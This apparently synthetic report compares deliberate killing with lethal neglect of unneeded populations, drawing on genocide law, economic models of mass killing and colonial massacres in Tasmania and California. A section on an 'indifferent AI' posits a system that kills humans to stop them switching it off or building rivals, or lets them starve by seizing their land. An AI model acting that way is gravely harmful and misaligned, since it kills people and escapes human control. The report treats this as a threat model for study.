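# Deliberate Killing and Lethal Neglect of Populations No Longer Needed

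## What counts as killing a population and what counts as letting it die

Deliberate killing and lethal neglect are two ways a group in power can cause the death of a population it has no use for. It can kill people directly, by shooting or gassing them, or it can take away, withhold or divert the food, land, water or shelter they live on and leave them to die. It can also keep them alive, though it gains nothing by doing so. Historians and lawyers know these courses of action from famines, colonial wars and genocides. They now matter for artificial intelligence too, because an AI system that came to hold power over humans might have no use for their work and no concern for their welfare. To ask whether such a system would kill people or let them die, and whether the difference would matter to them, we first have to distinguish the two, which is harder than the terms suggest.

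A population is "no longer needed" when the stronger party can do without its labor, taxes and military service. The phrase describes a relation between two parties, not the worth of the people. The same villagers may be indispensable to a landlord who lives off their rents and useless to a mining company that wants the ground under their houses. Being unneeded also differs from being in the way. A ruler who needs the harvest has a reason to keep the harvesters alive, even if he despises them. He loses that reason when he no longer needs them, but a reason to kill them arises only if they also occupy land that someone wants, eat grain that someone could sell, might revolt, or are hated.

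### From shooting to failing to rescue

Most real cases fall somewhere between a firing squad and a neighbor who looks away. Roughly in order of how directly the stronger party causes the deaths, the main courses are these:

1. The stronger party shoots, gasses or poisons people so that they die. This is active killing.
2. It drives people into a place where they cannot live, such as a desert or a walled quarter with almost no food coming in.
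3. It ends the food, income, shelter or care that people have come to depend on. This is withdrawal of subsistence.
4. It takes land, food, energy or water that people live on and uses it for something else. This is resource diversion.
5. It fails to rescue people who are starving for reasons it had no hand in, though it could.

Withdrawal, diversion and failure to rescue all count as lethal neglect, whether or not anyone wants the deaths. Expulsion is hard to classify as either neglect or active killing, because soldiers use direct force to move people who then die of thirst or typhus. The order of the middle items is also debatable, since seizing a people's fields is in one way more active than stopping a ration.

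The order of the scale does not track the number of dead either. *Genocide, Starvation and Famine* (2023), a chapter in the Cambridge World History of Genocide, argues that depriving a targeted group of food and water can do as much harm as killing its members and may reach more of them, yet people treat the acts that produce starvation as lesser crimes. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether killing is worse than letting die, but one can place a case on the scale without settling that dispute.

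### Three tests

To classify a case as killing or letting die, it helps to ask whether the stronger party intended the deaths, whether it foresaw them, and whether it had created the population's dependence.

One way to identify the aim is to ask whether the plan would have failed if the people had survived. A general who wanted them dead would have failed and would try again, while one who wanted their valley would have it and might not care where they went. By this test, much starvation has had an aim other than killing. In *The purposes of starvation*, Conley and de Waal (2019) list nine objectives that leaders have pursued through mass starvation. Extermination is one, and others include weakening a population to control it, gaining territory, flushing people out of an area, punishment, theft and feeding an army.

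When a government has one of these other purposes, hunger can be a means to it or a side effect. During the Ethiopian famine of 1983–1985, the country's foreign minister told an American diplomat that food was "a major element in our strategy against the secessionists" (quoted in David Marcus, *Famine Crimes in International Law*, 2003). A government with that strategy needs its opponents to go hungry, even if it does not need them to die. If a government sells grain abroad to pay for machinery, it needs neither, and any deaths that follow are by-product deaths, meaning deaths caused by an activity that has another purpose and would go ahead whether or not anyone died.

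Foresight ranges from near certainty to a risk that any competent official would have noticed, and it can change over time. Planners may honestly expect a new farm policy to raise the harvest, then receive the first reports of deaths. Continuing the policy after that is a different act from starting it, so foresight has to be judged again at each stage.

The dependence test separates withdrawal from failure to rescue. A man who pulls up the ladder and then watches a stranger drown has done something closer to killing than a man who only watches. A rough check is whether the people would have had enough to eat if the stronger party had never been there. This check has a weakness, because help can also create dependence. An aid agency that feeds refugees for twenty years and then runs out of money has left them dependent, though many would have died at the start without it. It therefore matters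 whether the stronger party closed off other ways of living, by taking the fields or forbidding people to leave, or only offered one that had not existed before.

### Marcus's four degrees

Marcus's article applies a similar scheme to governments. He coined the word "faminogenic" for conduct that creates a famine or helps to create one, and he sorts such conduct into four degrees, summarized in DeFalco's *Conceptualizing Famine as a Subject of International Criminal Justice* (2017). In the first degree, a government intentionally uses hunger to exterminate people it finds troublesome. In the second, it recklessly continues policies that cause famine after learning that many people are starving. In the third, an authoritarian government ignores mass hunger out of indifference. In the fourth, the government is too incompetent or corrupt to respond.

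An invented case shows how the degree can change while the number of dead stays the same. Suppose a government once converted a valley's grain fields to cotton and has since fed the valley's 100,000 cotton pickers from state stores. Harvesting machines then replace the pickers, and the minister of supply stops sending them grain.

The conduct is intentional if the minister gives this order so that the pickers will die, and posts guards on the roads to keep them in. It is reckless if the minister gives the order to save money, expecting the pickers to find work in the city, but leaves it in force after reading district doctors' reports of mass deaths. It is indifference if the pickers have always grown their own food, a drought ruins it, and the minister does nothing despite having full granaries and the same reports. It is incompetence if the minister orders relief at once but officials sell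 the grain and the trucks break down.

The reckless minister and the indifferent one have read the same reports and may care equally little about the deaths, but the reckless minister's own order is causing them.

Marcus holds that existing international law criminalizes only intentional and reckless conduct. This fits what criminal law usually requires, an act that caused the harm and a guilty state of mind. The indifferent minister has the knowledge but did not cause the drought, and the incompetent minister tried to help. Marcus thinks the law's coverage of even intentional and reckless conduct is only "patch-work", and he calls for new crimes specific to famine.

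DeFalco disagrees about the remedy. He sees famine as a way of committing existing crimes, and thinks that attributing famines to omissions misunderstands how modern famines happen. If he is right, some governments that look indifferent will turn out to have exported grain, closed roads or turned relief away, and would belong in the reckless or intentional categories instead.

### What the law asks for

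The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as any of five acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". These acts include killing members of the group and, under Article II(c), deliberately inflicting on it "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". A population that has merely become useless to someone is not such a group. The Convention would cover the cotton pickers only if they also shared, for instance, a religion or an ethnicity and the minister meant to destroy them as that group.

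The commission that prepared the ground for the International Criminal Court broke Article II(c) into five elements, which DeFalco sets out:

- The perpetrator inflicted certain conditions of life on one or more people.
- Those people belonged to a national, ethnic, racial or religious group.
- The perpetrator intended to destroy that group, in whole or in part.
- The conditions were calculated to bring about its physical destruction.
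- The conduct was part of a clear pattern of similar acts against the group, or could by itself destroy it.

The physical element of this is fairly easy to satisfy. The commission gave the denial of food and medical services as examples. The international tribunal for Rwanda, in its judgment on Jean-Paul Akayesu, listed putting a group on a subsistence diet, systematically expelling its members from their homes and reducing essential medical care below the minimum. In another judgment, the same tribunal included conditions that could destroy a group "if left to run their course", which suggests that a court need not wait for the group to die.

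Such cases fail for lack of proven intent. The official must have caused the starvation with the goal of destroying the group, or a substantial part of it; knowing that people would starve is not enough. The trial of Adolf Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961 shows how narrow that requirement can be. Before the Nazi leadership adopted its plan to exterminate the Jews of Europe, Eichmann had organized deportations with complete disregard for the lives of the deported, and many died. The judges found that he had foreseen these deaths and had even wished for them, but they did not find it proved that he had aimed at extermination at that stage, so they treated the early deportations as crimes against humanity instead.

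Perpetrators seldom write down their aim, so courts infer it from what the perpetrators did. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires that intent to destroy be the only reasonable inference from the conduct. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026), published a few months before the Court's latest genocide ruling, described the Court's standards of proof as built to keep findings of genocide rare. In the Bosnian case, the Court held a state responsible only for failing to prevent and punish genocide.

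That changed in November 2026 with the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The judges found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, they accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 killed, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Becker and Trapp (2026) point out in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that this was the first time the Court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide.

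The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but they thought that forced displacement and collective punishment were each a reasonable explanation of the conduct. Klamberg (2026), in *The Only Reasonable Inference*, notes that all the judges required the intent to destroy to be the only reasonable inference, but not the only intent, so an army could intend both to drive a people off its land and to destroy that people. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, object that the majority's approach makes it hard to tell genocide from ethnic cleansing and from crimes against humanity.

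The ruling is less of a breakthrough for deaths by deprivation alone than it may look. The Court did examine Article II(c), and it seems to have found against Myanmar there, because it rejected only one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia alleged, apparently the one about preventing births. But the evidence of intent included massacres, mass rape and burned villages. A government that only cuts rations leaves no such evidence, and can nearly always offer another explanation, such as a shortage of money or the needs of a war.

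The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, offers prosecutors a somewhat easier route. It makes extermination a crime against humanity, and the victims need not belong to any particular kind of group. In a talk published by the World Peace Foundation, *Tom Dannenbaum on international criminal law and starvation*, the legal scholar explains that the definition expressly includes depriving people of food or medicine. The deprivation must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a state's or an organization's policy. Dannenbaum expects famine atrocities to meet this threshold almost every time.

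Under the Statute, a person also intends a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events, even if it isn't their purpose. The minister who reads the doctors' reports and leaves the order in force comes close to meeting this test. Some doubt remains because the definition of extermination refers to conditions "calculated" to destroy part of a population, and a defense lawyer could argue that this word requires more than knowledge.

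The larger obstacle is proving causation. Starvation takes months, and disease, drought and war cause some of the deaths, so a prosecutor has trouble tying particular deaths to a particular person's decision. Dannenbaum notes that the war crime of starving civilians as a method of warfare avoids this problem because it requires no proof that anyone died. But it applies only in armed conflict, so it would not cover a government that starves its own people in peacetime. DeFalco reports that, as of 2017, no international prosecution had been based on famine alone. He suggests this is partly because a famine has no single moment of obviously criminal action to build a trial around.

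### Genocide by attrition

The genocide scholar Helen Fein proposed the term "genocide by attrition" for deaths that these rules tend to miss. The process begins when a state strips a group of its civil and political rights, and then of its land, livestock, property or jobs. Often the state also crowds the group into a place without enough food, fuel or clean water. People die of hunger, cold and epidemics. Drawing partly on the Warsaw ghetto, Fein argues that this can start before anyone has decided to exterminate the group. By then, officials have already placed its members outside what she calls the universe of obligation, the circle of people they feel bound to protect.

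Of the three tests, this concept relies most on foresight and created dependence. Fein keeps intent but infers it from the policies themselves, which a court might not accept if it requires intent to be the only reasonable inference. The concept is also useful because it describes how a population can die when the people in charge do not much care either way, which is close to the situation that worries some people about AI.

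### An indifferent AI

An indifferent AI has goals that give no weight, for or against, to whether humans live. Those goals might concern power plants, computation, or anything else. An AI that held a grudge against humans, or valued them even slightly, would not be indifferent. Lawyers made their categories for people and states, and no existing court could try an indifferent AI, but the factual questions behind the three tests apply to it fairly well.

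An indifferent AI, by definition, does not aim at human deaths for their own sake, but it could still kill people as a means to its goal, just as a general who wants a valley for its cotton may massacre the people who live there. If people were likely to switch the system off or build a rival to it, killing them could serve whatever goal it had. If they survived the first attempt, the plan would have failed and the system would have the same reason to try again, so this would be active killing. Indifference therefore does not by itself put an AI at the neglectful end of the scale.

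Foresight applies too, perhaps more clearly than it does to a ministry, since a system able to run an economy could presumably work out what happens to people whose farmland it takes. A human official who learns of mass deaths might reconsider out of pity, shame or fear of a trial, but a system that gives human survival no weight would change course only if the deaths interfered with something else it was pursuing.

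Whether people depend on AI systems can be judged without knowing the systems' goals. If AI systems had taken over farming, electricity and transport, and people had lost the means to provide for themselves, stopping those services would be withdrawal of subsistence. If people still grew their own food, an AI that merely ignored them would do them no harm. The danger would be that it took their fields and water, and the resulting deaths would be by-products.

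The word "indifferent" can mislead here, because Marcus uses it for governments that ignore mass hunger they did not cause. An AI that covered farmland with factories and kept building while people starved would be more like the reckless minister, because it would knowingly continue the activity that was causing the deaths. To match Marcus's indifferent government, it would have to leave the farms and rivers alone and then do nothing when a drought came.

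## Economic models of a ruler who gains nothing from a population's labor

Economists have modeled a ruler who cares about his own group's income and, like an indifferent AI, gives no weight to whether other people live. In *Strategic Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) ask when such a ruler would gain by killing part of the population. They predict that mass killings are most likely in polarized countries with large natural resource incomes, low labor productivity, and rules that limit how unequally a government can share out the money. The prediction about labor matters most here because a ruler can more easily do without people whose work produces little.

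### The model

Two groups share a country of N people. Group i has Ni members, and group j, which rules, has Nj. Each person produces output b per period, so the country produces bN. It also earns an income R from resources such as oil or diamonds, and R does not depend on the size of the population. If group i rebels, the war destroys an amount d, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the population.

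The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much both groups care about the future. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 1 that arrives next period is worth 0.9 today. An income of 1 per period forever is then worth 1/(1 − δ) = 10 if it starts now and 9 if it starts next period.

In the simplest case the group in power has unlimited power. It can take the country's whole income and kill as many members of the other group as it likes. Peace then holds if

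R < (d − bN)(1 − δ) + bδNj

To see why, compare what the ruler would lose by killing group i with what it costs him to live with it.

If the ruler collects this period's income and then kills the whole group, he keeps the resource income but loses the group's output, bNi, in every later period. The present value of that loss is δbNi/(1 − δ).

If he lets group i live, he must give it enough to make peace more attractive than rebellion. A rebellion succeeds with probability Ni/N. The winners would take this period's income minus the war damage, which is bN + R − d. They would then kill group j in their turn and live on their own output plus the resources, bNi + R, in every later period. If the rebellion fails, they get nothing. The price of peace is therefore

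(Ni/N) × [bN + R − d + δ(bNi + R)/(1 − δ)]

The ruler prefers peace if the output he would lose by killing is worth more than this price. Dividing both sides by Ni, multiplying by N and by (1 − δ), and collecting the terms in R gives the condition above.

### A worked example

Suppose group i has 40 members and group j has 60, with δ = 0.9, d = 5 and R = 30. If each person produces 1, the right-hand side is (5 − 100) × 0.1 + 0.9 × 60, or 44.5. Resource income is 30, which is less than that, so peace holds. If people produce nothing, the right-hand side falls to 5 × 0.1, or 0.5. Resource income now exceeds it, so the ruler kills.

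| Output per person (b) | Output lost by killing group i | Price of peace | Peace holds if R is below | Outcome at R = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 302 | 44.5 | Peace |
| 0.5 | 180 | 210 | 22.5 | Killing |
| 0 | 0 | 118 | 0.5 | Killing |

The ruler in this example switches from peace to killing when output per person falls below about 0.67. At that point people still produce quite a lot, but less than it costs to keep them from rebelling, so in this model the danger starts well before labor becomes worthless.

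War damage does little to protect a population that produces nothing. With b = 0, the condition becomes d > R/(1 − δ), so a war would protect the population only if it destroyed more than the resources will ever be worth. In the example, the damage would have to exceed 300, while annual income is 30.

The ruler's patience matters more while people still work, because killing them saves the price of peace immediately but loses their output only later. At b = 1, a less patient ruler (δ = 0.8) faces a threshold of 29 and kills them, while the more patient ruler with the same income keeps the peace.

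The threshold also depends on the relative size of the groups. If 40 people rule over 60, the threshold at b = 1 drops from 44.5 to 26.5, and the ruler kills people who are fully productive. A large subject group is more likely to win a war and has more output of its own to enjoy afterward, so the ruler must give each of its members more to avoid a war. This result depends on the model's setup, however. In an earlier version, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner's *Strategic Mass Killings* (2010), a group's minimum share of public spending depends on its size, and larger groups have more to gain from massacres.

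### Where the motive comes from

In the bottom row of the table, the ruler's whole gain from killing people is the 118 he would otherwise have paid to keep the peace. He would have paid it only because they might win a rebellion, so their uselessness alone does not explain why he kills them.

If group i can neither win a war nor disrupt anything the ruler owns, perhaps because he has an army of machines, he no longer has to give the group anything to keep the peace. With b = 1, killing the group would lose him 360, because its members hand over everything they produce. With b = 0, he collects 30 per period whether they live or die, worth 300 in all, and gains nothing by killing them. In this model, the motive to kill comes from the group's claim on income that the ruler could otherwise keep.

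A group's claim to a share of resource income can also rest on law or outside pressure. In the working-paper version of the model, Esteban and colleagues found that forcing a bad government to treat a minority better can make massacres more attractive. Suppose a peace treaty entitles the 40 people in the example to 40 percent of the resource income. They now cost the ruler 12 per period, so a ruler who used to give them nothing has a reason to reduce their number. Esteban and colleagues point to Darfur, where the killings began in 2003, as Sudan was becoming a larger oil producer and after peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. In *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016) therefore warn against judging a threat of intervention, or a minimum standard for the treatment of defeated minorities, without considering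 the country's economy and social divisions.

The same reasoning would explain why mass killings are much more common in civil wars than in interstate wars. A defeated domestic group will go on demanding its share of the victor's budget, while a defeated foreign population usually has no claim on it. In the working paper's count, 50 of the 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000 involved mass killings, and none of the 23 interstate wars did. But civil and interstate wars differ in many other ways, including how easily soldiers can tell a fighter from a civilian.

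### The costs of killing, neglect and upkeep

If the survivors would have no enforceable claim, the ruler in the model is indifferent between killing people and letting them live. The model omits the food needed to keep people alive and assumes that killing them takes no resources. Esteban and colleagues also explicitly group killing with forced displacement, since both shrink the opposing group. A prediction of what a ruler would do with a powerless population that produces nothing has to account for the resources needed to feed, kill or displace people.

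*You Shall Not Overkill* (Ferrero 2013) models a ruler who wants to remove a group and chooses the cheapest combination of assimilation, deportation and extermination. Extermination is a means to an end in this model, so a ruler who kills fewer people than another may only have faced different costs for these methods.

Killing can be expensive. According to *Economics and Genocide* (Brauer and Anderton, 2014), perpetrators have to identify the victims, round them up, transport them, and hold them with at least a little food and shelter. The people who do this work are not farming or running factories in the meantime. The regime may also need a police force to control members of its own group who object, and it may lose goodwill abroad. Costs rise where victims can scatter over open country. Settlers on the American frontier had a large advantage in force, but California's legislature still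 set aside $1.1 million in 1851 and 1852 for militia campaigns against Native Americans, according to *For Being Aboriginal* (Brauer and Caruso, 2015).

Willing killers can also be scarce. According to research reviewed in Hoeffler's *Development and the Risk of Mass Atrocities* (2016), leaders in Bosnia and Rwanda found it difficult to use regular soldiers against civilians and recruited thugs instead, some of them from prisons.

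Neglect avoids many of these expenses, but it is slow. Starving people have weeks or months in which to steal, flee or fight, and the ruler may have to guard granaries and roads. If he instead keeps people alive, he pays for their food and shelter for as long as they live and gives up other uses of the land and energy they use. They may also turn on him one day.

The table below compares the three courses for a population of 40 that produces nothing. The numbers are invented and only illustrate how the costs interact. Each is a total over the whole future, in the same units as R.

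| Course (invented numbers) | Cost of killing or guarding | Cost of upkeep | Expected damage from the remaining threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active killing | 12 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Lethal neglect | 2 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Keeping people alive | 0 | 20 | 4 | 24 |

With these numbers the ruler lets people starve. If they lived near the power stations, and the damage they were expected to do while starving rose from 8 to 16, neglect would cost 19 in total and killing, at 15, would become the cheapest course. In general the ruler prefers killing to neglect if the damage prevented by a quick death exceeds the extra expense of killing, which is 9 in this table.

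If the population poses no threat, the damage column is zero. Killing then costs 12, neglect 3 and upkeep 20, so neglect is cheapest. But upkeep is the figure most likely to change as technology improves. If machines could feed and house people for less than 3, keeping them alive would be the cheapest option even for a ruler who did not care about them. Much of the debate about AI therefore depends on estimates of what sparing humans would cost.

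Upkeep can also be close to zero without new technology if people feed themselves on land that nobody else wants. Once the ruler wants the land, their upkeep includes everything he could have earned from it, so taking the land and leaving them without support costs him less than letting them stay.

The table leaves out expulsion, which may cost less than any option it lists if a border is open. Brauer and Anderton think a ruler who only wants a group removed would presumably find it cheaper to let its members leave. Neighboring states can prevent this by closing their borders.

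A ruler who chooses by cost will also switch methods in response to prevention. Brauer and Anderton observe that a credible threat to punish the use of chemical weapons may not end a slaughter, because the killers can use another method. In the table, a foreign power that raised the cost of massacre from 12 to 50 would change nothing, since the ruler had already chosen starvation. To save the population, the foreign power would have to make neglect more costly or pay for the upkeep itself.

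### Tests on countries and ethnic groups

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions on countries and on ethnic groups. For countries, they covered the world from 1960 to 2007, using a list of mass killings that the Political Instability Task Force compiled under the political scientist Barbara Harff. For groups, they used Minorities at Risk, a dataset on ethnic minorities, to examine which groups within a country became victims.

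The results broadly support the prediction about resources. As Hoeffler summarizes them, countries that had high oil income or produced diamonds had a higher risk of mass killing. An ethnic group was more likely to become a victim if its home region produced oil or diamonds, or had good soil. Groups already involved in a civil conflict were also at higher risk. The level of democracy, which earlier studies had treated as central, had no robust association with mass killings.

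The group-level finding is more persuasive. An oil-rich country may differ from its neighbors in many ways besides oil, but a comparison of groups can show whether the killing is concentrated where the oil is. The finding on soil fits the idea that killers want what a group owns. It fits less well with the idea that productive people are safe, since farmers on good soil presumably produce more. A ruler who can settle his own people on the land may not care how well its current occupants farm it.

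These tests are better evidence of the danger's direction than of its size. Harff's own study of countries that had suffered wars or political collapse between 1955 and 1997 gives some sense of scale for the noneconomic factors. She estimated that a country with an earlier genocide or political mass murder was more than three times as likely as one without to suffer a new one. A country at the 75th percentile of political upheaval faced 1.7 times the risk of a country at the 25th.

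Hoeffler raises several doubts about the economic results in her review. She writes of correlates rather than causes because few of the studies address the possibility that cause and effect run in both directions. For instance, a massacre lowers income, and the resulting hardship could make another massacre more likely. Montalvo and Reynal-Querol found no significant relationship between genocides from 1960 to 1999 and income from natural resources.

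She also points out that the analysis by Esteban and colleagues includes killings by rebels as well as by governments. Oil is a plausible motive for governments because they can sign contracts with the international companies that drill for it. Rebels mostly can't, but they commit much of the violence against civilians. Another study in the review found that rebels who earned money from gemstones or drugs were no more violent toward civilians than other rebels.

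The prediction about labor productivity matters most for a population no longer needed, but it has the weakest support. Researchers usually use income per person as a proxy for productivity. Esteban and colleagues found a significant association between income and mass killing, but Rummel and Harff, in separate studies, did not. Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat, whose data go back to 1820, found that the risk of mass killing first rises with income and then falls.

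Even a clean correlation would be hard to interpret. Richer countries tend to be more democratic, and they have better courts and better-paid armies that do not need to loot. If their governments rarely massacre people, that could be because workers are too valuable to kill or because judges and voters would stop it. The data also come almost entirely from countries where most people's labor was worth something, and no country in the data had an output per person near zero.

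Research on how armies and rebels support themselves offers a closer test of whether being needed protects people. Fighters who depend on local civilians for food, recruits and information have a reason to treat them with some restraint. Several studies in Hoeffler's review suggest that this restraint weakens when money comes from elsewhere. Salehyan, Siroky and Wood found that foreign funding reduces rebels' incentive to win civilians over. Querido found that African governments killed more civilians in countries with oil and diamonds, which Hoeffler thinks could reflect the same independence from local support. Azam and Hoeffler, who measured violence by the number of refugees, found more of it in African countries that received more aid, though donors may also send more aid where people are already fleeing.

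Usefulness can also endanger people. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay studied 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found that governments were more likely to commit mass killings when guerrillas had strong civilian support. Villagers who feed an army are valuable to it and, for the same reason, a target for its enemy. In these studies, usefulness protects people only if they are useful to whoever is in a position to kill them.

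None of this evidence separates killing from neglect. According to the working paper by Esteban and colleagues, the most widely accepted minimum for a mass killing is an intentional massacre of at least 50,000 civilians. If a government let the same number starve because it had stopped paying attention, their deaths would not meet that definition.

### The objection from ideology

Many scholars doubt that calculations of this kind explain genocide. Perpetrators often kill people who own little and threaten nobody, and they spend money and soldiers on it that they need elsewhere. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Hoeffler quotes, thinks that killing people by category seems to "flout the usual motives of gain, fear, and vengeance". Harff's statistics point the same way. She found the risk of genocide highest in autocracies whose leaders either promoted an ideology that excluded some group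 or came from an ethnic minority themselves. (The danger of minority rule, at least, is also what the worked example would lead one to expect.)

There is also causal evidence that propaganda increases violence. In 1994, some Rwandan villages could receive radio broadcasts of hate speech against the Tutsi minority, while hills blocked the signal to others. Yanagizawa-Drott used this difference to show that the broadcasts increased militia violence in the villages that received them, and that the violence then spread to nearby villages.

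In their working paper, Esteban and colleagues grant that mass killings look like the work of hatred and uncontrolled passion, but note that perpetrators have usually planned them meticulously. They quote the sociologist Michael Mann's claim that "all cases of cleansing involve material interests", and set out to explain the decision to exterminate as strategic, however leaders justified it. On this view, leaders use ideology to present the decision and recruit people to carry it out, but they make the decision because of who gets the income.

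Some local evidence supports them. André and Platteau had surveyed a community in northwestern Rwanda before the genocide and traced the survivors afterward. Only one person there had been identified as Tutsi, yet about 5 percent of the population died. Many of the victims were Hutu who owned more land than their neighbors or had a reputation as troublemakers. People evidently used the genocide to settle scores and seize property. These motives explain why some people joined in once the killing was under way, but not why the leaders in the capital ordered it.

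The reply is therefore only partial. A correlation between oil and massacres is compatible with a large role for ideology, because a leader who wants an oil field still has to decide that the people living on it do not matter. One motive can also replace the other over time. Brauer and Caruso describe how settlers in California at first wanted the land of the Yana, a people of about 3,000, for ranching, hunting and mining, and how the campaign against them became "an ideology of total annihilation". By then the cost comparison no longer applied because, in terms of the table, the killers had come to value the deaths themselves, and no saving on upkeep would have changed their minds.

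The objection is much weaker for an indifferent AI, which by definition hates no one. Such a system would fit the economists' assumptions better than most human rulers have. It would also face fewer constraints than those rulers, because it would not have to find soldiers willing to shoot civilians.

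## Populations killed for their land when settlers did not need their labor

In the nineteenth century, settlers in California, Tasmania and Tierra del Fuego took land from people whose labor they mostly did not need, and within a few decades most of those people were dead. The historian Patrick Wolfe thought their deaths were connected to the settlers' lack of need for their labor. In an interview, The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*, he contrasted such colonies with slavery. Slave owners needed slaves' labor and so went to some lengths to keep them alive, while settlers valued Indigenous people only for the land they could take from them. Wolfe called the result a "logic of elimination".

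Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, distinguishes elimination in this sense from genocide, although he holds that it has at times become genocidal. Settlers want to replace the existing society with their own on the same land, and they may achieve this by driving people away. That aim alone does not explain why settlers so often shot the inhabitants.

### How frontier killing escalated

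*Patterns of frontier genocide 1803–1910* (Madley, 2004) compares the Aboriginal Tasmanians, the Yuki of northern California and the Herero of Namibia, and finds much the same sequence in each case. Settlers first take land and food sources, and often abduct or abuse women. The dispossessed people then attack settlers and livestock. The settlers retaliate but cannot quickly beat an enemy who raids and disappears, so their government approves a campaign against the whole population. During or after the campaign, it confines the survivors in camps or reservations, where hunger, cold and disease kill many more.

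The table sets out the three cases, with a separate row for the Yuki because their destruction is unusually well documented.

| People | Before | After | Who killed them | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | About 6,000 in 1803; 1,500 in 1824 | Under 300 in 1835; 46 in 1847 | Soldiers, settlers, stock-keepers | Colonial government |
| Native Californians | 150,000 in 1846 | 30,000 in 1873 | Vigilantes, state militia, US Army | California and the US Congress |
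| Yuki (part of the row above) | 6,000–20,000 in 1854 | 300–600 in 1864 | Settlers, state militia, some soldiers | California and the US Congress |
| Selk'nam | 3,500–4,000 around 1880 | 279 in 1919 | Ranch hands, hired hunters, gold prospectors | Sheep ranchers |

### Tasmania

*Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803–1871* (2023) estimates that there were 6,000 Aboriginal Tasmanians at the start of British colonization. For the first two decades, there were few colonists. They competed with Aboriginal people for kangaroo, sometimes violently, but did not yet need most of the island.

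According to Moses (2000), in *An antipodean genocide?*, the colonial authorities at first wanted small farms on the English model and encouraged Aboriginal people to take up farming. This changed after Britain cut its duty on Australian wool in 1822 to a sixth of the duty on German wool. Large sheep runs left no place for Aboriginal farmers, and the colony had convicts to mind the sheep. Between 1816 and 1828 the number of sheep in Tasmania rose from about 55,000 to about 790,000. Pasture and farmland came to cover nearly 30 percent of the island, including the best hunting grounds.

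Aboriginal Tasmanians went to war in 1826. In two years they made more than 100 attacks and killed 42 colonists, and in 1828 they attacked twice as often as in 1827. The 450 soldiers in the interior had trained for European battles and could not catch them. In November 1828 Lieutenant Governor George Arthur declared martial law. He told settlers not to use arms until other ways of driving Aboriginal people off had failed, but Madley points out that the declaration made it legal to kill them until they had gone. Colonists shot ten Aboriginal people at Moulting Lagoon the following January and five in the Eastern Marshes in March. From May 1829 armed parties hunted Aboriginal people, and in 1830 the government offered five pounds for each adult captured alive.

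Nobody counted the dead. The journalist Henry Melville, writing in 1835, believed that martial law had destroyed more than two thirds of the Aboriginal population within a year. He also wrote of "thousands" killed in the war, which cannot be right if only 1,500 people were alive in 1824. Violence was still probably the main cause of the population's fall from 1,500 to under 300.

The earlier and larger fall in population is harder to explain. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, quoted in *Tasmanian Genocide* from Twain's Geography, thought that disease had killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians by 1830. Estimates of the population before 1803 range from 3,000 to 15,000, so the loss by 1824 could be anywhere from 1,500 to 13,500 people. The estimated share of deaths due to killing depends heavily on which population estimate is used.

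The government's negotiator, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded or forced the last 300 or so to leave the main island, and by February 1835 he had moved them to Flinders Island, off the north coast. They were no longer in the sheep farmers' way, and the shooting stopped. But that year the settlement's surgeon, James Allen, warned that the water was bad and that people were dying of cold because they had too few blankets and lived in damp huts. A visiting officer predicted in 1836 that they would die out within 25 years unless conditions improved. The government changed almost nothing until it closed the camp in 1847. By then, three quarters of the people Robinson had removed were dead, most commonly of respiratory disease. Madley allows that officials may not have planned these deaths. On the scale used earlier in this report, the officials had moved from active killing to lethal neglect,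 and they continued the neglect after repeated warnings.

### California

The count of killings is much better for California, where Madley spent years compiling it. USC Shoah Foundation's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* summarizes the results. Between 1846 and 1873, vigilantes, militiamen and soldiers killed between 9,492 and 16,094 Native people, and probably more, in 370 massacres and hundreds of smaller incidents. Native people killed fewer than 1,500 non-Native people in the same period.

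The Native population fell by about 120,000 over those years, so the documented killings make up 8 to 13 percent of the decline. Disease, hunger, exposure and a lower birth rate account for most of the rest. Sherburne Cook, who studied the decline in the 1940s, attributed 60 percent of it to disease. Such percentages make the causes look more separate than they were. If militiamen drove a family into the mountains in winter and its children died of pneumonia, the children would be counted as deaths from disease.

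Most of the money for the militia campaigns came from the public. California's legislature set aside more than $1.5 million for them between 1851 and 1860, and Congress voted about $1.3 million to reimburse the state. A rancher who wanted Native people killed or driven out of a valley could therefore expect taxpayers to cover much of the cost.

The Yuki lived in and around Round Valley, 25,000 acres of flat grassland about 150 miles north of San Francisco. *California's Yuki Indians* (Madley, 2008) covers the ten years in which their number fell by at least 90 percent. From 1856 ranchers drove in hundreds of cattle, which ate the plants the Yuki lived on and kept the Yuki from the rest. One settler chased women out of a clover field because he wanted the clover for hay. The Yuki began to eat the settlers' animals, and another settler estimated that his neighbors had killed ten or fifteen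 people for every steer. In 1857 the Yuki killed settlers for the first time, and some settlers then talked openly of exterminating them. In May 1859 settlers killed 240 people to avenge one stallion.

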